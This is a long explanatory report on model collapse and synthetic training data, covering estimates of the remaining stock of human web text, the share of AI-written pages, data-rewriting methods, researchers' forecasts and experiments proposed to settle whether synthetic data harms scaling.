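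Hodel and West's experiment supports using several teachers, with the complication about training time. The benefit depends on how different the teachers are. Jiang and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.81 between answers from DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, about the same as Schaeffer and colleagues found among repeated answers from one model. Using both as teachers may therefore add little variety over using one. Teachers that specialise in different subjects or learned from different languages would be a more promising mixture than several general chatbots.

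Sampling methods change how a model chooses among possible next tokens, usually through a setting called temperature. Suppose a model gives "river" a probability of 80% and "thief" 20%. A temperature of 2 changes these to about 67% and 33%, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%. Xie and Hu note that low temperatures are especially harmful in a chain of models because they remove rare choices from the text that the next model learns from. Hodel and West found that drawing tokens at random, instead of always searching for the most probable continuation, helped reduce collapse. However, high temperatures tend to make text incoherent.

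Min-p sampling is meant to avoid this by excluding tokens that are much less probable than the most probable one. When Jiang and colleagues used it at a temperature of 2, it reduced extreme repetition, but most answers remained similar. They concluded that the solution should include changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that min-p is a poor test of sampling methods in general, because human ratings collected by min-p's own developers do not show that it increases variety.

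No sampling method can recover a fact that the model has lost. Other remedies act on the model's confidence during training, but a change in confidence is not in itself evidence that a remedy has preserved knowledge. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) finds that focal loss, a relative of truncated cross-entropy that gives confident predictions less weight, leaves a self-trained model underconfident. Adjusting a single temperature largely corrects this.

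Fresh human data can restore what a model has lost. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 10% new human text per round was enough to keep the output varied. Hodel and West also replaced 10% of the synthetic text with original Wikipedia text in each round. This slowed the collapse, although the number of models had a greater effect. But the models in *ForTIFAI* received new human text at every stage and still got worse on the oldest material. New text restores only the subjects it covers, so developers also need to keep training on the old text.

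Fresh human data for open-ended requests has become hard to get. To establish a human baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot that paid people online to answer three of the prompts. They left the results out because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

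## The supply of human text, and what the answer means for scaling

If people submit chatbot text even when researchers pay them to write their own, developers can't count on getting more human text whenever they need it. A few thousand good example answers or preference judgements may be enough, but pre-training needs trillions of tokens. How much developers will have to rely on synthetic data depends on how much human text exists and how much use they can get from it.

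### How much public text there is

The best-known estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that the largest training runs would start using all of it between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate.

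They started from Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

raw stock = number of pages × bytes per page ÷ bytes per token

These middle values give about 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues treated each number as uncertain, and their simulation produced a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

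Much of this text is too poor to train on. Based on earlier filtering experiments, they assumed that developers could use 10% to 40% of it after removing duplicates. They then adjusted upwards, because a model can learn more from a text by training on it several times. If a developer keeps 20% of the 510 trillion tokens, about 100 trillion tokens of different usable text remain. If repetition triples their value, the result is about 300 trillion, so the headline figure already includes the gain from repetition.

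In 2022, Epoch AI expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It revised the forecast after learning that carefully filtered web pages can be better training text than books and scientific papers, which raised its estimate of good text fivefold, and that repeating text does little harm, which added another factor of two to five. It does not appear to have revised the estimate since 2024.

For the demand side, Villalobos and colleagues averaged two projections. One extended the past growth of training sets, 2.4-fold a year, from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other started from computing power. The most efficient training uses about 20 tokens per parameter, and each token costs about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter, so

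tokens needed = √(20 ÷ 6 × total operations)

The amount of text needed grows with the square root of computing power, so a developer with five times the computing power needs only about 2.2 times the text. Under this rule, a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations would use up the stock of human text. Many developers train smaller models on more text than the rule suggests, because smaller models are cheaper to run once trained. Doing this to a moderate degree would use up the stock sooner, in 2027.

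Computing power is roughly on the expected path. Epoch AI reports that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is a hundredth of the amount that would use up the stock of human text. If fivefold annual growth continues, training runs would reach that amount just under three years after Grok 4's July 2025 release, in the middle of 2028.

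Disclosed training sets are further behind. If training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, the largest would now contain nearly 60 trillion. The largest recent one disclosed is DeepSeek's, which pre-trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026). That is slightly less than the 36 trillion that Epoch AI lists for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025. Soofi S used about 27 trillion, and K2-Horizon used 22 trillion, nearly half of it synthetic. For two models with a focus on Korean, *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion tokens and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) about 8.2 trillion, both including synthetic text.

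Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, against 23 trillion for the smaller model released on the same day. The larger figure is far out of line with the rest of the table and needs confirmation before anyone relies on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the size of their training sets, which could well be larger than DeepSeek's.

Open developers are not close to running out of public text, but they are short of good text, and they can face that shortage long before they use 300 trillion tokens. This is why they already repeat and rewrite the best pages, as the Soofi S team did. Developers also use one another's data. About 70% of Motif 3's corpus comes from Nvidia's public Nemotron collection, and the K2-Horizon team used parts of the same collection. If that collection is missing something, several supposedly independent models will be missing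 it too.

### How much of the new web a model wrote

Epoch AI's estimate counts human text, but web crawlers also collect machine-written text. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured the machine-written share in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. They drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, taken between January 2021 and July 2026, and ran the text through the detector Open Pangram. In the latest snapshot, 10% of the pages showed signs of AI authorship. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

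"Signs of AI authorship" can include articles that a person wrote and a chatbot heavily edited, as well as text that a chatbot wrote from scratch. The detector scores each page from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely machine-written), and Bestvater and colleagues counted every page that scored 0.2 or higher. Their result is a share of pages, which could differ from the share of tokens if machine-written pages are longer or shorter than others.

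The 35% figure is less reliable than the 10% figure. Only about 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, so the figure for July 2026 is based on at most 1,500 pages, and pages with dates are not a random sample. Dolezal and colleagues, whom the Pew team cites, also found 35% for newly published websites, using the Internet Archive and a different method. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* notes that other reports give different figures.

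Detectors flag some human-written pages and miss some machine-written ones, but these errors change the estimate for the web as a whole only slightly. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, when hardly any web text came from a chatbot, so nearly all of those flags were mistakes. If it still flags 1% of human-written pages and catches every machine-written one, a measured share of 10% means a true share of about 9%. If it catches only 80% of machine-written pages, the true share is about 11%.

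False alarms can change the estimate a lot for particular kinds of page. On .edu sites, which mostly belong to American universities, the detector flagged 1.0% of pages in early 2026, but it had already flagged about 0.5% before ChatGPT existed, so perhaps half of the pages flagged in 2026 are false alarms.

The Pew team also compared Open Pangram with the same company's commercial detector on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96% of them. Much of that agreement could be chance, because people wrote nearly all the pages. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. That implies chance alone would have produced agreement on about 90% of pages. The detectors are good enough to follow a trend across thousands of pages, but a developer who uses one to judge a single page will often be wrong.

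About a third of new pages are machine-written, which leaves a human share of 65%. In Wang and colleagues' theorem on contaminated training, the human share of new data often limits learning only when it is below one half. But the share of pages on .com sites flagged as machine-written rose from 4.7% in late 2024 to 9.4% in early 2026. If the machine-written share of new pages keeps rising too, the human share will eventually fall below one half. The theorem describes simple statistical models, though, so the threshold for a large language model may be different.

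### Protecting and adding to the human supply

Archives from before 2022 are the most dependable defence. Common Crawl's snapshots go back to 2008, and a page in a 2021 snapshot can't contain text from ChatGPT, even if a detector flags it. The crawl date is enough to establish this, so nobody has to infer the text's origin from its wording. Archives also keep pages that have since vanished from the web. Estimates of the share of links that die each year range from 2% to 16%.

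A developer who used only such archives would still have most of the web's text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web grows by 0% to 10% a year, and even at 10%, it was about two thirds of its present size four years ago. But the missing text includes everything people have written about later events, products and discoveries, which older text cannot replace.

For newer text, developers need filters. If 35% of new pages are machine-written, and a filter removes 90% of those along with 1% of the human pages, about 5% of the remaining pages are machine-written. If the filter catches only 70% of the machine-written pages, that share is 14%. Either result is a large improvement, as long as the human pages removed are not all of one kind. They might be, because a filter can mistake repetitive legal and medical documents, or the work of people who write like chatbots, for machine-written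 text.

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, avoid judging single pages and score a whole collection instead. They measure how varied its vocabulary is, how quickly rare word sequences thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each text is. (Machine-written text tends to be about equally predictable to all of them.) They then compare the collection with a sample of text from before chatbots. If the three measures were independent, the score would be

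score = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃²)

where each d is the distance from the old text's average, divided by that measure's normal variation. A collection that is off by 2, 1 and 2 would score 3. The full formula also corrects for measures that move together, so that the same fault doesn't count twice.

Scores of this kind can rank collections by contamination even when an unfamiliar family of models wrote the synthetic part. Choosing the score at which to flag a collection is harder. With a simple threshold, the method flagged clean collections four times as often as intended, and Myakala and colleagues needed a separate set of clean texts to correct this. They also tested whether removing the suspicious parts improves a model. At their small scale, contamination hadn't measurably hurt accuracy, so there was no loss to recover, and removing more text than was synthetic risked doing harm. Whether filtering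 out machine-written text is worth losing the human text removed with it remains an open question.

Better records of where text comes from would remove much of this guesswork. Chatbot companies could put a hidden statistical signal, or watermark, into their models' text, and publishers could record how they produced each page. So far, most web pages don't even include a publication date.

Private and licensed text is another source. DeepSeek's model card for V4 lists both public and licensed data, without giving an amount of licensed data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging services each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, and that adding them to the public web would delay a shortage by about a year and a half. They doubt that developers will ever use much of this text, because people did not write it for training, its quality is low and it is split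 among competing companies. Developers can also get more out of text that is already public. For A.X K2, the Korean company SKT used a model specialised in Korean documents to recover text from PDF files, since web crawls often capture such text badly.

Paying people to write can't replace the web. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller, targeted collections are more practical. At the same speed, about 115 people would write a billion tokens in a year. Nobody could type that fast all day while also thinking, but even at a tenth of the speed, a large company could afford to commission a billion tokens on subjects that its models handle badly.

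### Stretching a fixed stock

The simplest way to get more out of a text is to train on it again. Villalobos and colleagues rely on Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), who found that repeating data, or adding program code, can make up for losing as much as 75% of the text. After about four passes, each further repetition helps noticeably less. Muennighoff's team estimated that unlimited repetition is equivalent to having at most 3 to 15 times the original data. Villalobos and colleagues capped the gain at 5 times, because higher values would require a very wasteful number of passes.

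Developers can gain more from rewriting text than from repeating it. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) presents a method called SynPro. Yu and Xiong trained models with 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters on between 0.8 and 4 billion tokens, a tenth of the text needed for efficient training. They chose a tenth because they expect the next generation of frontier models to need about ten times as much text as exists.

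SynPro trains a small model to rewrite web pages, either as better prose or in a new format such as questions and answers. Reinforcement learning rewards this rewriter for text that is well written, faithful to its source, and useful to the model being trained on its output. To estimate usefulness, Yu and Xiong train that model briefly on a separate reference collection and check whether it then predicts the rewritten text better. If it does, the model can probably learn similar things from both. Whenever that model stops improving, they update the rewriter and have it write new versions of the same pages.

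Yu and Xiong express the result in effective tokens, the amount of unrepeated human text that would bring a model to the same test scores in a single pass. SynPro yielded 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as plain repetition. The two larger models did better than models trained on an equal amount of fresh human text, though Yu and Xiong warn that this comparison isn't like for like. They also report that the rewritten text kept the variety of the original instead of clustering around a few patterns.

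Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, got smaller gains. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on just 200 million tokens of web text (164,000 documents), with no limit on training time. They measured test loss on ordinary web text, which is harder to improve with synthetic data than scores on exam-like questions. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 rewrote each document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. Test loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, as much as it would have with 1.48 times the human text, and had almost stopped falling by the 32nd version.

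The order of the rewritten texts also matters. Developers usually shuffle them among other documents. Kim and colleagues instead joined all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc" with the original at the end, which raised the gain to 1.64. They suspect that a model learns more from producing a detailed original from its vaguer summaries than from doing the reverse. In a third method, the team inserted explanations, written by Llama, of how each part of a document leads to the next. This gave the largest gain, 1.80, and its advantage over shuffled rewrites was still growing as the number of versions increased.

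These gains take a lot of synthetic text. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens, so 32 versions of every document come to about 3.7 billion tokens, nearly 19 times the human text they came from. Together they gave the same gain as adding 48% more human text. A developer who counts synthetic tokens as equal to human ones will badly overestimate the supply of training data.

The gap between 1.8 and 5.2 has several likely causes. Yu and Xiong measured test scores, and their rewriter learned to favour text that resembles a collection of instructions and questions, so some of the gain may come from practice with the tests' format. Kim and colleagues also had a stronger baseline, because they tuned the number of repetitions and the safeguards against overfitting for the human text alone.

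Both results may be partly due to the rewriting models. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, some 75,000 times as many as Kim and colleagues used for their own model, and could have added knowledge that the 164,000 documents don't contain. Kim and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain the whole gain, and Yu and Xiong reward their rewriter for staying close to the source. But a frontier developer has no outside model trained on 75,000 times as much text as its own. Neither experiment shows what happens when the best available model rewrites text for its own successor.

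### How much time a multiplier buys

Suppose the gains do carry over to the largest models. The time that a one-off gain lasts is

years gained = ln(gain) ÷ ln(yearly growth in data use)

If data use grows 2.5-fold a year, a one-time fourfold gain lasts only about a year and a half, because the growth compounds.

The right growth rate is uncertain, but growth in computing power is probably a better guide than past growth in datasets to how much text developers could use from now on. If computing power grows fivefold a year, the square-root rule implies 2.2-fold growth in text, and a fourfold gain lasts about 1.7 years. Epoch AI gives a rate of 3.7-fold a year for language datasets, at which the same gain lasts just over a year. But that trend goes back to 2010, when a training set could consist of a few million words, and disclosed totals have hardly grown since early 2025.

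| Method | Gain | Years bought at 2.2-fold growth | Years bought at 3.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled rewrites | 1.48 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Megadocs with explanations | 1.80 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| SynPro, lowest result | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| SynPro, highest result | 5.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The same formula gives the time until the stock runs out. DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens would have to grow about ninefold to reach 300 trillion, which takes 2.8 years at the slower rate and 1.7 at the faster one, so the stock would run out in 2028 or 2029. SynPro's best result would delay that to between 2029 and 2031, but to put off the shortage indefinitely, developers would need a comparable improvement every year or two, or a source of text that doesn't become less useful as they use more of it.

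### When the generator cuts off the tail

All of these calculations express a gain as a single number, as if stretching text were the same as adding more of it. *A Tale of Tails* (2024), an earlier paper by Dohmatob and colleagues, explains why stretched text can help less with rare facts than with common ones.

Imagine ranking facts by how often people mention them, so that the fact at rank i turns up with a probability proportional to 1/i^β. The exponent β, which is greater than 1, describes how quickly the tail thins out. A model learns a fact once it has seen it, and it makes an error whenever a question concerns a fact it has never seen. Now suppose that the training text comes from a generator that only knows the facts up to rank k. Apart from constant factors,

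test error ≈ T^(−(β − 1)/β) + k^(−(β − 1))

where T is the number of training examples. The first term covers facts that the generator knows but that haven't come up yet. It shrinks towards zero as T grows. The second covers facts beyond the cut-off. It doesn't contain T at all, so more generated text can't reduce it.

With β = 2, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, the formula becomes 1/√T + 1/k. For a generator that knows the 1,000 most common facts, the errors are:

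| Training examples | Error with human text | Error with generated text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 10 billion | 0.00001 | 0.00101 |

In a small experiment, human and generated text give almost the same error. At 10 billion examples, the error with generated text is a hundred times higher. A developer who tests a synthetic data set only on small models could miss the level at which the error stops falling.

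The floor matches the generator's own error. A generator that has learned roughly 1,000 facts must have been trained on about a million human examples, which leaves it with an error of about 0.001. Without outside information or a check, a model trained on unlimited text from that generator can match it but not surpass it.

Adding human text removes the error floor, but slowly. If a tenth of the 10 billion examples are human, facts beyond the cut-off appear only in that tenth. The model's error drops to about 0.00003, which is far below the floor but no better than a billion human examples would achieve alone, because the nine billion generated examples contribute nothing in the tail.

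The theory treats knowledge as a list of separate facts, which leaves out anything a model can work out from what it knows. It also fits some kinds of synthetic data better than others. The cut-off applies fully to a textbook chapter that a model writes from a prompt alone, but much less to faithful rewrites of web pages or to solutions that pass a test.

### Three outcomes for scaling

If synthetic data cause no lasting fall in capability (level A), no growing loss of rare cases or variety (level B) and still bring gains worth their cost (level C), it no longer matters much when human text runs out, because models can produce text in any quantity. By 2024 OpenAI's models alone were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, which is more than DeepSeek used to train V4. At the efficiency that Niklaus and colleagues reached with a small generator, rewriting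 30 trillion tokens would take around 900,000 processor-hours, less than a fifth of what the Olmo team used for synthetic post-training data.

Computing power and the supply of verifiers and tasks would then both limit progress. Villalobos and colleagues point to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which learned from synthetic geometry problems alone. In both cases a program could check the results. Far fewer programs can grade a legal argument or a plan for a hospital. Tasks also stop being useful once a model can solve them. Developers would spend much more on new test environments, hard problems and expert graders than on collecting text.

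Level C is the least certain part of this outcome for text without a check. A failure at level C would look like the flattening after 32 rewrites per document.

Suppose instead that only level A holds. Average scores keep rising with computing power, and most users see steady progress. Models get better at handling rare facts, small languages and unusual ways of writing only as fast as developers obtain human text that contains them. In the example with β = 2, the error in the tail is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of human text. If the supply of human text grows by 10% a year, that error falls by about 5% a year, while the amount of text used in training more than doubles each year.

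Human text would become more valuable in this outcome even as its share of the training set fell. Old archives would keep their value, and developers with licensed collections or users willing to contribute text would have an advantage that competitors couldn't match by buying more processors. Commissioning new writing would also make sense, since a billion tokens on neglected subjects could improve coverage of rare material more than a trillion rewritten tokens. Developers would also have reason to re-examine their quality filters, since the pages they reject may be the only ones that mention a particular obscure subject.

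If level A fails, and synthetic text lowers overall capability in ways that developers can't correct, the shortage of human text forecast for 2026 to 2032 would constrain scaling, though progress wouldn't stop immediately. Developers could keep enlarging their models without adding text, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that computing could grow up to a hundredfold this way before the gains level off. At fivefold growth a year, that would take just under three years. Images and video would help somewhat, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that they are equivalent to about 300 trillion and 1,350 trillion tokens respectively, too little to prevent a shortage for long.

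After that, models would need information from sources other than existing documents, such as conversations with users, sensors or the results of experiments. Villalobos and colleagues think this will probably become necessary anyway if AI is to go beyond what people already know. Reinforcement learning on programs and proofs is an early form of it, and could still work if level A failed only for unchecked text. Outside mathematics and software, though, experience is slow to collect. For example, to find out whether vinegar damages a new kind of kettle seal, somebody has to descale a kettle with it and wait to see whether the seal deteriorates.

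## What evidence would settle the forecast

Several researchers have predicted which of these outcomes will occur. Few gave a date, a measure or a threshold, so most could keep their view after almost any result.

### Who expects what

In March 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues made the most explicit forecast. They expect that test loss will not rise catastrophically or without limit. They also expect models to lose rare data and some clusters of similar examples, but don't know how much they will lose or how quickly. They are undecided about scaling laws, since synthetic data might relieve a shortage of text but still make each extra token less useful.

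They based this on five trends in pre-training: computing power is rising, the amount of data is rising, data quality is improving, synthetic text is being added to human text instead of replacing it, and the human share is falling. They gave more weight to studies that matched these trends. This supports the first part of the forecast much better than the second because, as they point out, nobody had worked out how accumulation affects anything other than test loss. They also concede that the trends could change and that they leave out every stage after pre-training, where models write most of the data.

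In *Shumailov Nature 2024 comments*, Rylan Schaeffer denied that collapse is a significant threat under current best practices. He had rerun the *Nature* paper's theoretical example and found that adding the synthetic data to the existing data avoided the collapse.

Yarin Gal of Oxford University, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, argued in June 2025 that collapse is an important consideration but not an imminent disaster, according to Communications of the ACM's *The Collapse of GPT*. His view is consistent with the original warning from Shumailov and colleagues, which covered only indiscriminate use of model-written text. Gal sees no danger in using synthetic data once, for example to add rare cases to a set of medical images. The danger comes from a chain in which each step depends on the output of the last.

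Along with his reassurance, Gal advises companies not to train on synthetic data they generated themselves. Developers do not follow this advice, which would rule out reinforcement learning in its usual form. Gal might accept such data if a verifier has selected it, because he also thinks that selection helps. People already do some of this selection by not posting a chatbot's worst answers.

Ilia Shumailov suggested in Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs* that the quality of data may decline. According to the article, big AI companies can prevent this type of collapse, but there could be consequences as more people use language models to train their own chatbots. A forecast about the leading labs could therefore be right even if smaller developers run into trouble.

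The prediction that progress will stall comes mainly from Elvis Dohmatob and Julia Kempe, who wrote *Strong Model Collapse* with colleagues. The version presented at a 2025 conference reports that one synthetic example per thousand can be enough to stop larger training sets from helping. By the paper's formula, the error floor at that share is only a millionth of the mismatch between human and synthetic data, so a model could still be good when it stops improving. Ott nevertheless reads this line of work as a sign that long-term use of synthetic data could fundamentally limit the benefits of scale.

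Their colleague Yunzhen Feng put it more practically, telling Communications of the ACM that developers who naively mix human and synthetic data can still reach similar performance, but need much more data, computing and money. This forecast is about level C (gains worth their cost) and covers only unchecked data. Feng and colleagues were more hopeful about data that pass a check.

Feng told Transformer in 2024 that nobody had tried training on synthetic data at the scale needed to find out. Developers have since trained on trillions of synthetic tokens. But the experiment Feng had in mind also needs a full-size model trained on human text for comparison, and the K2-Horizon team, for one, did not train one.

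Yasser Roudi, who worked on the single-data-point theorem, told Live Science in 2026 that some experts expect high-quality human data to run out by the end of the year, and called the danger from synthetic data "almost existential". (Villalobos and colleagues gave 2028 as their middle estimate for when all usable public text would run out.) But in King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism*, Roudi predicts that computer scientists will have the tools to prevent such a disaster. Nobody has yet shown that the theorem's remedy works for large neural networks.

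AI lab staff are harder to hold to a forecast. In 2024, Transformer contrasted the alarm over the *Nature* paper with claims from people at AI companies that synthetic data already worked, but it named none of those people and quoted no prediction. Staff know far more than outsiders about how their models are trained, but their employers have a commercial interest in the answer.

No forecasting platform appears to have a question on model collapse itself. The closest ones are on Manifold, where people bet play money. In one, *By 2025 end, will it be generally agreed upon*, people bet on whether text written by language models would be considered better training data than human text. This could mean training purely on earlier models' output, generation after generation, or having a model clean up or summarise the training data. One commenter would have bet no on the first reading and yes on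 the second.

Another question, Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Most improvements in best AI systems*, asks whether AI systems will mostly improve because developers used the previous generation to build the next. At one point the odds were 41% for the start of 2027 and 66% for the start of 2030, with very little betting. Synthetic data would count, but so would a model that designs a better architecture or writes faster training code, so the answer could be yes even if synthetic text were useless.

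### What the capability trend shows

The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, rose from about 142 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1) to 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Over the same period, open developers disclosed increasing amounts of synthetic data, up to the 10 trillion tokens in K2-Horizon's corpus.

This is good evidence against the popular version of the fear, that model-written text would have made new models useless by now. If synthetic data had damaged the leading models badly enough to outweigh everything else their developers did, the best score would have stalled or fallen, but it rose about 14 points a year.

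The trend is weaker evidence about level A (no lasting fall in overall capability), because that level compares a model with the one its developer could have built without the synthetic data. The index would have risen by the same 25 points whether synthetic data lowered the leading models' scores by 5 points and other improvements added 30, or synthetic data added 10 and other improvements added 15. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, their computing power increased about seventeenfold in those 21 months, and the resulting gains could hide a considerable loss from synthetic data.

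The comparison has two other weaknesses. The developers who disclose most about their synthetic data do not build the highest-scoring models, while OpenAI, which built both o1 and GPT-6 Astra, does not disclose how much it uses. The index also follows the best released model at each date, so if a company ruined a model with bad synthetic data and never released it, the failure would not appear in the trend.

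The index provides almost no evidence about level B (no growing loss on rare cases or in variety). It mainly measures skills such as mathematics, programming and reasoning, for which developers have good verifiers. A model could forget facts about obscure villages and use a much narrower range of metaphors without its score falling.

Reports from users do not settle the matter either. Njeri (2026), in *Model Collapse*, writes that collapse is already affecting organisations. Saachin Bhatt, who founded an AI consultancy, disagrees in Techopedia's *Model Collapse*, saying he knows of no credible public evidence that training on model-written text has made any of the best-known models worse. Bhatt's statement is more careful, but most companies keep their training data secret, so the public would have little evidence even if such training had made those models worse. Live Science also reports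 no collapse in a deployed system, but suggests that bland or increasingly inaccurate answers could be signs of a minor one. However, preference training can also make answers bland, and chatbots have always made things up. Misconduct by AI agents isn't a sign of collapse either, unless an investigation traces it to synthetic training data.

AI labs' secrecy also holds back academic research. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Communications of the ACM that synthetic data could erase less represented groups from models' output, but that this has not been well studied. His colleague Diyi Yang attributed the gap partly to the lack of public checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

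### Rare knowledge in successive models

The cheapest useful test is a fixed exam on rare facts. An independent group would use web pages archived before 2022 to write several thousand questions, such as which kettles have a seal that vinegar damages. It would sort the questions by how many archived pages mention the answer, keep them private, and give them to every major new model with web search switched off.

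Factual accuracy is a better subject for this exam than writing quality. Myakala and colleagues cite research in which models kept producing grammatical, confident text long after their factual accuracy had begun to fall, so a reader who judged a model by its prose would notice the damage late.

A pessimist about level B should expect scores on the rarest facts to fall over several releases while scores on common facts hold steady or rise. If both rise, that supports the optimist, at least for knowledge. The exam needs many questions about rare facts to detect such changes. With 400 of them, the typical chance error in the difference between two models' scores can be as high as 3.5 percentage points, and with 4,000 it is at most about 1.1.

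If the group kept only the questions that today's models answer correctly, some of those answers would be lucky guesses, and the next models would seem to have lost knowledge that no earlier model had. Choosing questions by how often the facts they test appear in the archive avoids this.

A university, a government institute or Epoch AI could run the exam without developers' help. But a fall in scores would not show what caused it. A developer may have released a smaller model to save money, filtered out the web pages that held the facts, or trained the model to decline to answer when unsure. Scores could also rise despite a loss from synthetic text, because larger models remember more rare facts. The questions may also leak, since a company can store everything people send to its model.

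### Training runs that differ only in synthetic share

To identify the cause, a developer has to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of synthetic text. Small studies already do this. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) describes training single models with known synthetic proportions, to separate the effect of the mixture from the confounding effect of many different models' text on the web. Kang and colleagues did the same with models of at most 3 billion parameters.

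Any leading company could afford a larger version of this experiment, and so could some open developers, who would be more likely to publish the result. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²³ operations, at about 6 operations per parameter per token. Training four such models, with synthetic data making up 0%, 20%, 40% and 60% of the training data, would take less than half a percent of the computation used to train Grok 4.

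The hard part of the test is deciding what replaces the synthetic text in the 0% run. Using fresh human text would test whether a synthetic token is as useful as a human one. But a developer running out of human text would have to repeat what it has. Level A is about the choice between synthetic and repeated human text, so repeated human text is the fairest baseline. The test should include fresh human text as well.

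If models trained on more synthetic text did worse on human text or rare facts, and the gap widened with model size, that would strongly support Dohmatob and Kempe's prediction. The optimists would have similarly strong support if the mixed models matched or beat both baselines, including on rare facts. Higher scores only on exam-like questions could come from practice with the format. Some differences could also be due to chance, so each run needs at least one repetition with a different random seed. Because the test covers a single generation, even a clear success would leave open whether small errors build up over later generations.

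### Variety on the same prompts

Anyone who can pay for access to a chatbot can measure the variety of its answers, since this requires only the answers themselves. Gu and colleagues designed their measure for this purpose and suggest it as an early warning for deployed systems. A researcher would send every new model the same prompts with the same settings and save the answers before the company retires the model. Using 100 prompts and collecting 50 answers to each, as *Artificial Hivemind* did, would produce 5,000 answers per model.

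Their measure needs a correction if the number of answers changes between models, because it grows with the size of the sample even if variety stays the same:

corrected variety = measured variety − dimensions × ln(number of answers)

With 384 dimensions, doubling the number of answers adds about 266 to the uncorrected measure. The restarting chain of OPT-125M models lost only 151 over 50 generations, so a researcher who let the number of answers vary without correcting for it could miss the whole decline. Collecting four times as many answers halves the uncertainty in the corrected figure, regardless of how much text the model writes for other users.

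A steady fall in variety over several releases from several companies would count against level B. If variety stayed at today's low level, that would suggest a fixed gap, which is consistent with level B. But preference training, a new default temperature or hidden instructions to the chatbot can also change variety. Researchers can rule out some of these causes when developers release their base models. If variety fell in successive base models too, synthetic text in pre-training would be a much more likely cause.

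### Longer chains at a realistic size

The remaining test would show whether losses build up over generations of models. Most chains of language models so far have used OPT-125M or a similar model, often without any human data or checks. A better experiment could follow Schaeffer and colleagues' five trends, giving each generation more computing power, more data, better data, all the earlier text, and a smaller share of human text. Each model should also start from scratch, since Schaeffer and colleagues know of no frontier model whose pre-training continued from its predecessor's parameters.

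A first version could keep model size constant. Training three chains of five models, each model with 7 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, would take roughly a thousandth of the computing power used to train Grok 4, plus the computing power needed to generate the text. One chain would train on human text only, one on a mixture of human and unchecked synthetic text, and one on the same mixture with the filters and verifiers that developers use. After each generation, the team would measure test loss, knowledge of rare facts, and the variety of the model's output.

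If the losses in the checked chain shrank from one generation to the next, that would be the first direct evidence for the third premise at a useful scale. If rare knowledge kept falling by the same amount each generation, even with all the human text still in the collection, that would seriously weaken the optimistic case at level B.

Five generations may be too few to tell these apart. In the toy model, where every generation adds an error e, the total after five generations is 5e with no fresh human data, 4.1e with 10% and 1.9e with 50%. Ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide the difference between the first two, so the team would need more generations or several copies of each chain. A loss could also come from using a generator no better than the model it trains. Developers can avoid that by switching to a stronger generator.

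Pablo Villalobos told Communications of the ACM that he sees some signs of the opposite of collapse, where each model generates better data for the next, but he isn't sure this is possible. The same chains of models would test his idea.

### What disclosure rules reveal

Outsiders could learn much more from existing models if they knew how much synthetic text each was trained on. Two laws require developers to describe their training data, but neither requires them to disclose how much of it is synthetic.

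Under California's AB 2013, developers must disclose whether they used synthetic data generation to develop a system, and they may explain why. OpenAI and Anthropic have both answered yes, which forecasters already assumed. The law defines synthetic data generation as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. Rephrased web pages fit that definition well. It is less clear whether a model's judgment of which of two human-written answers is better also fits, even though such labels shape how a chatbot behaves.

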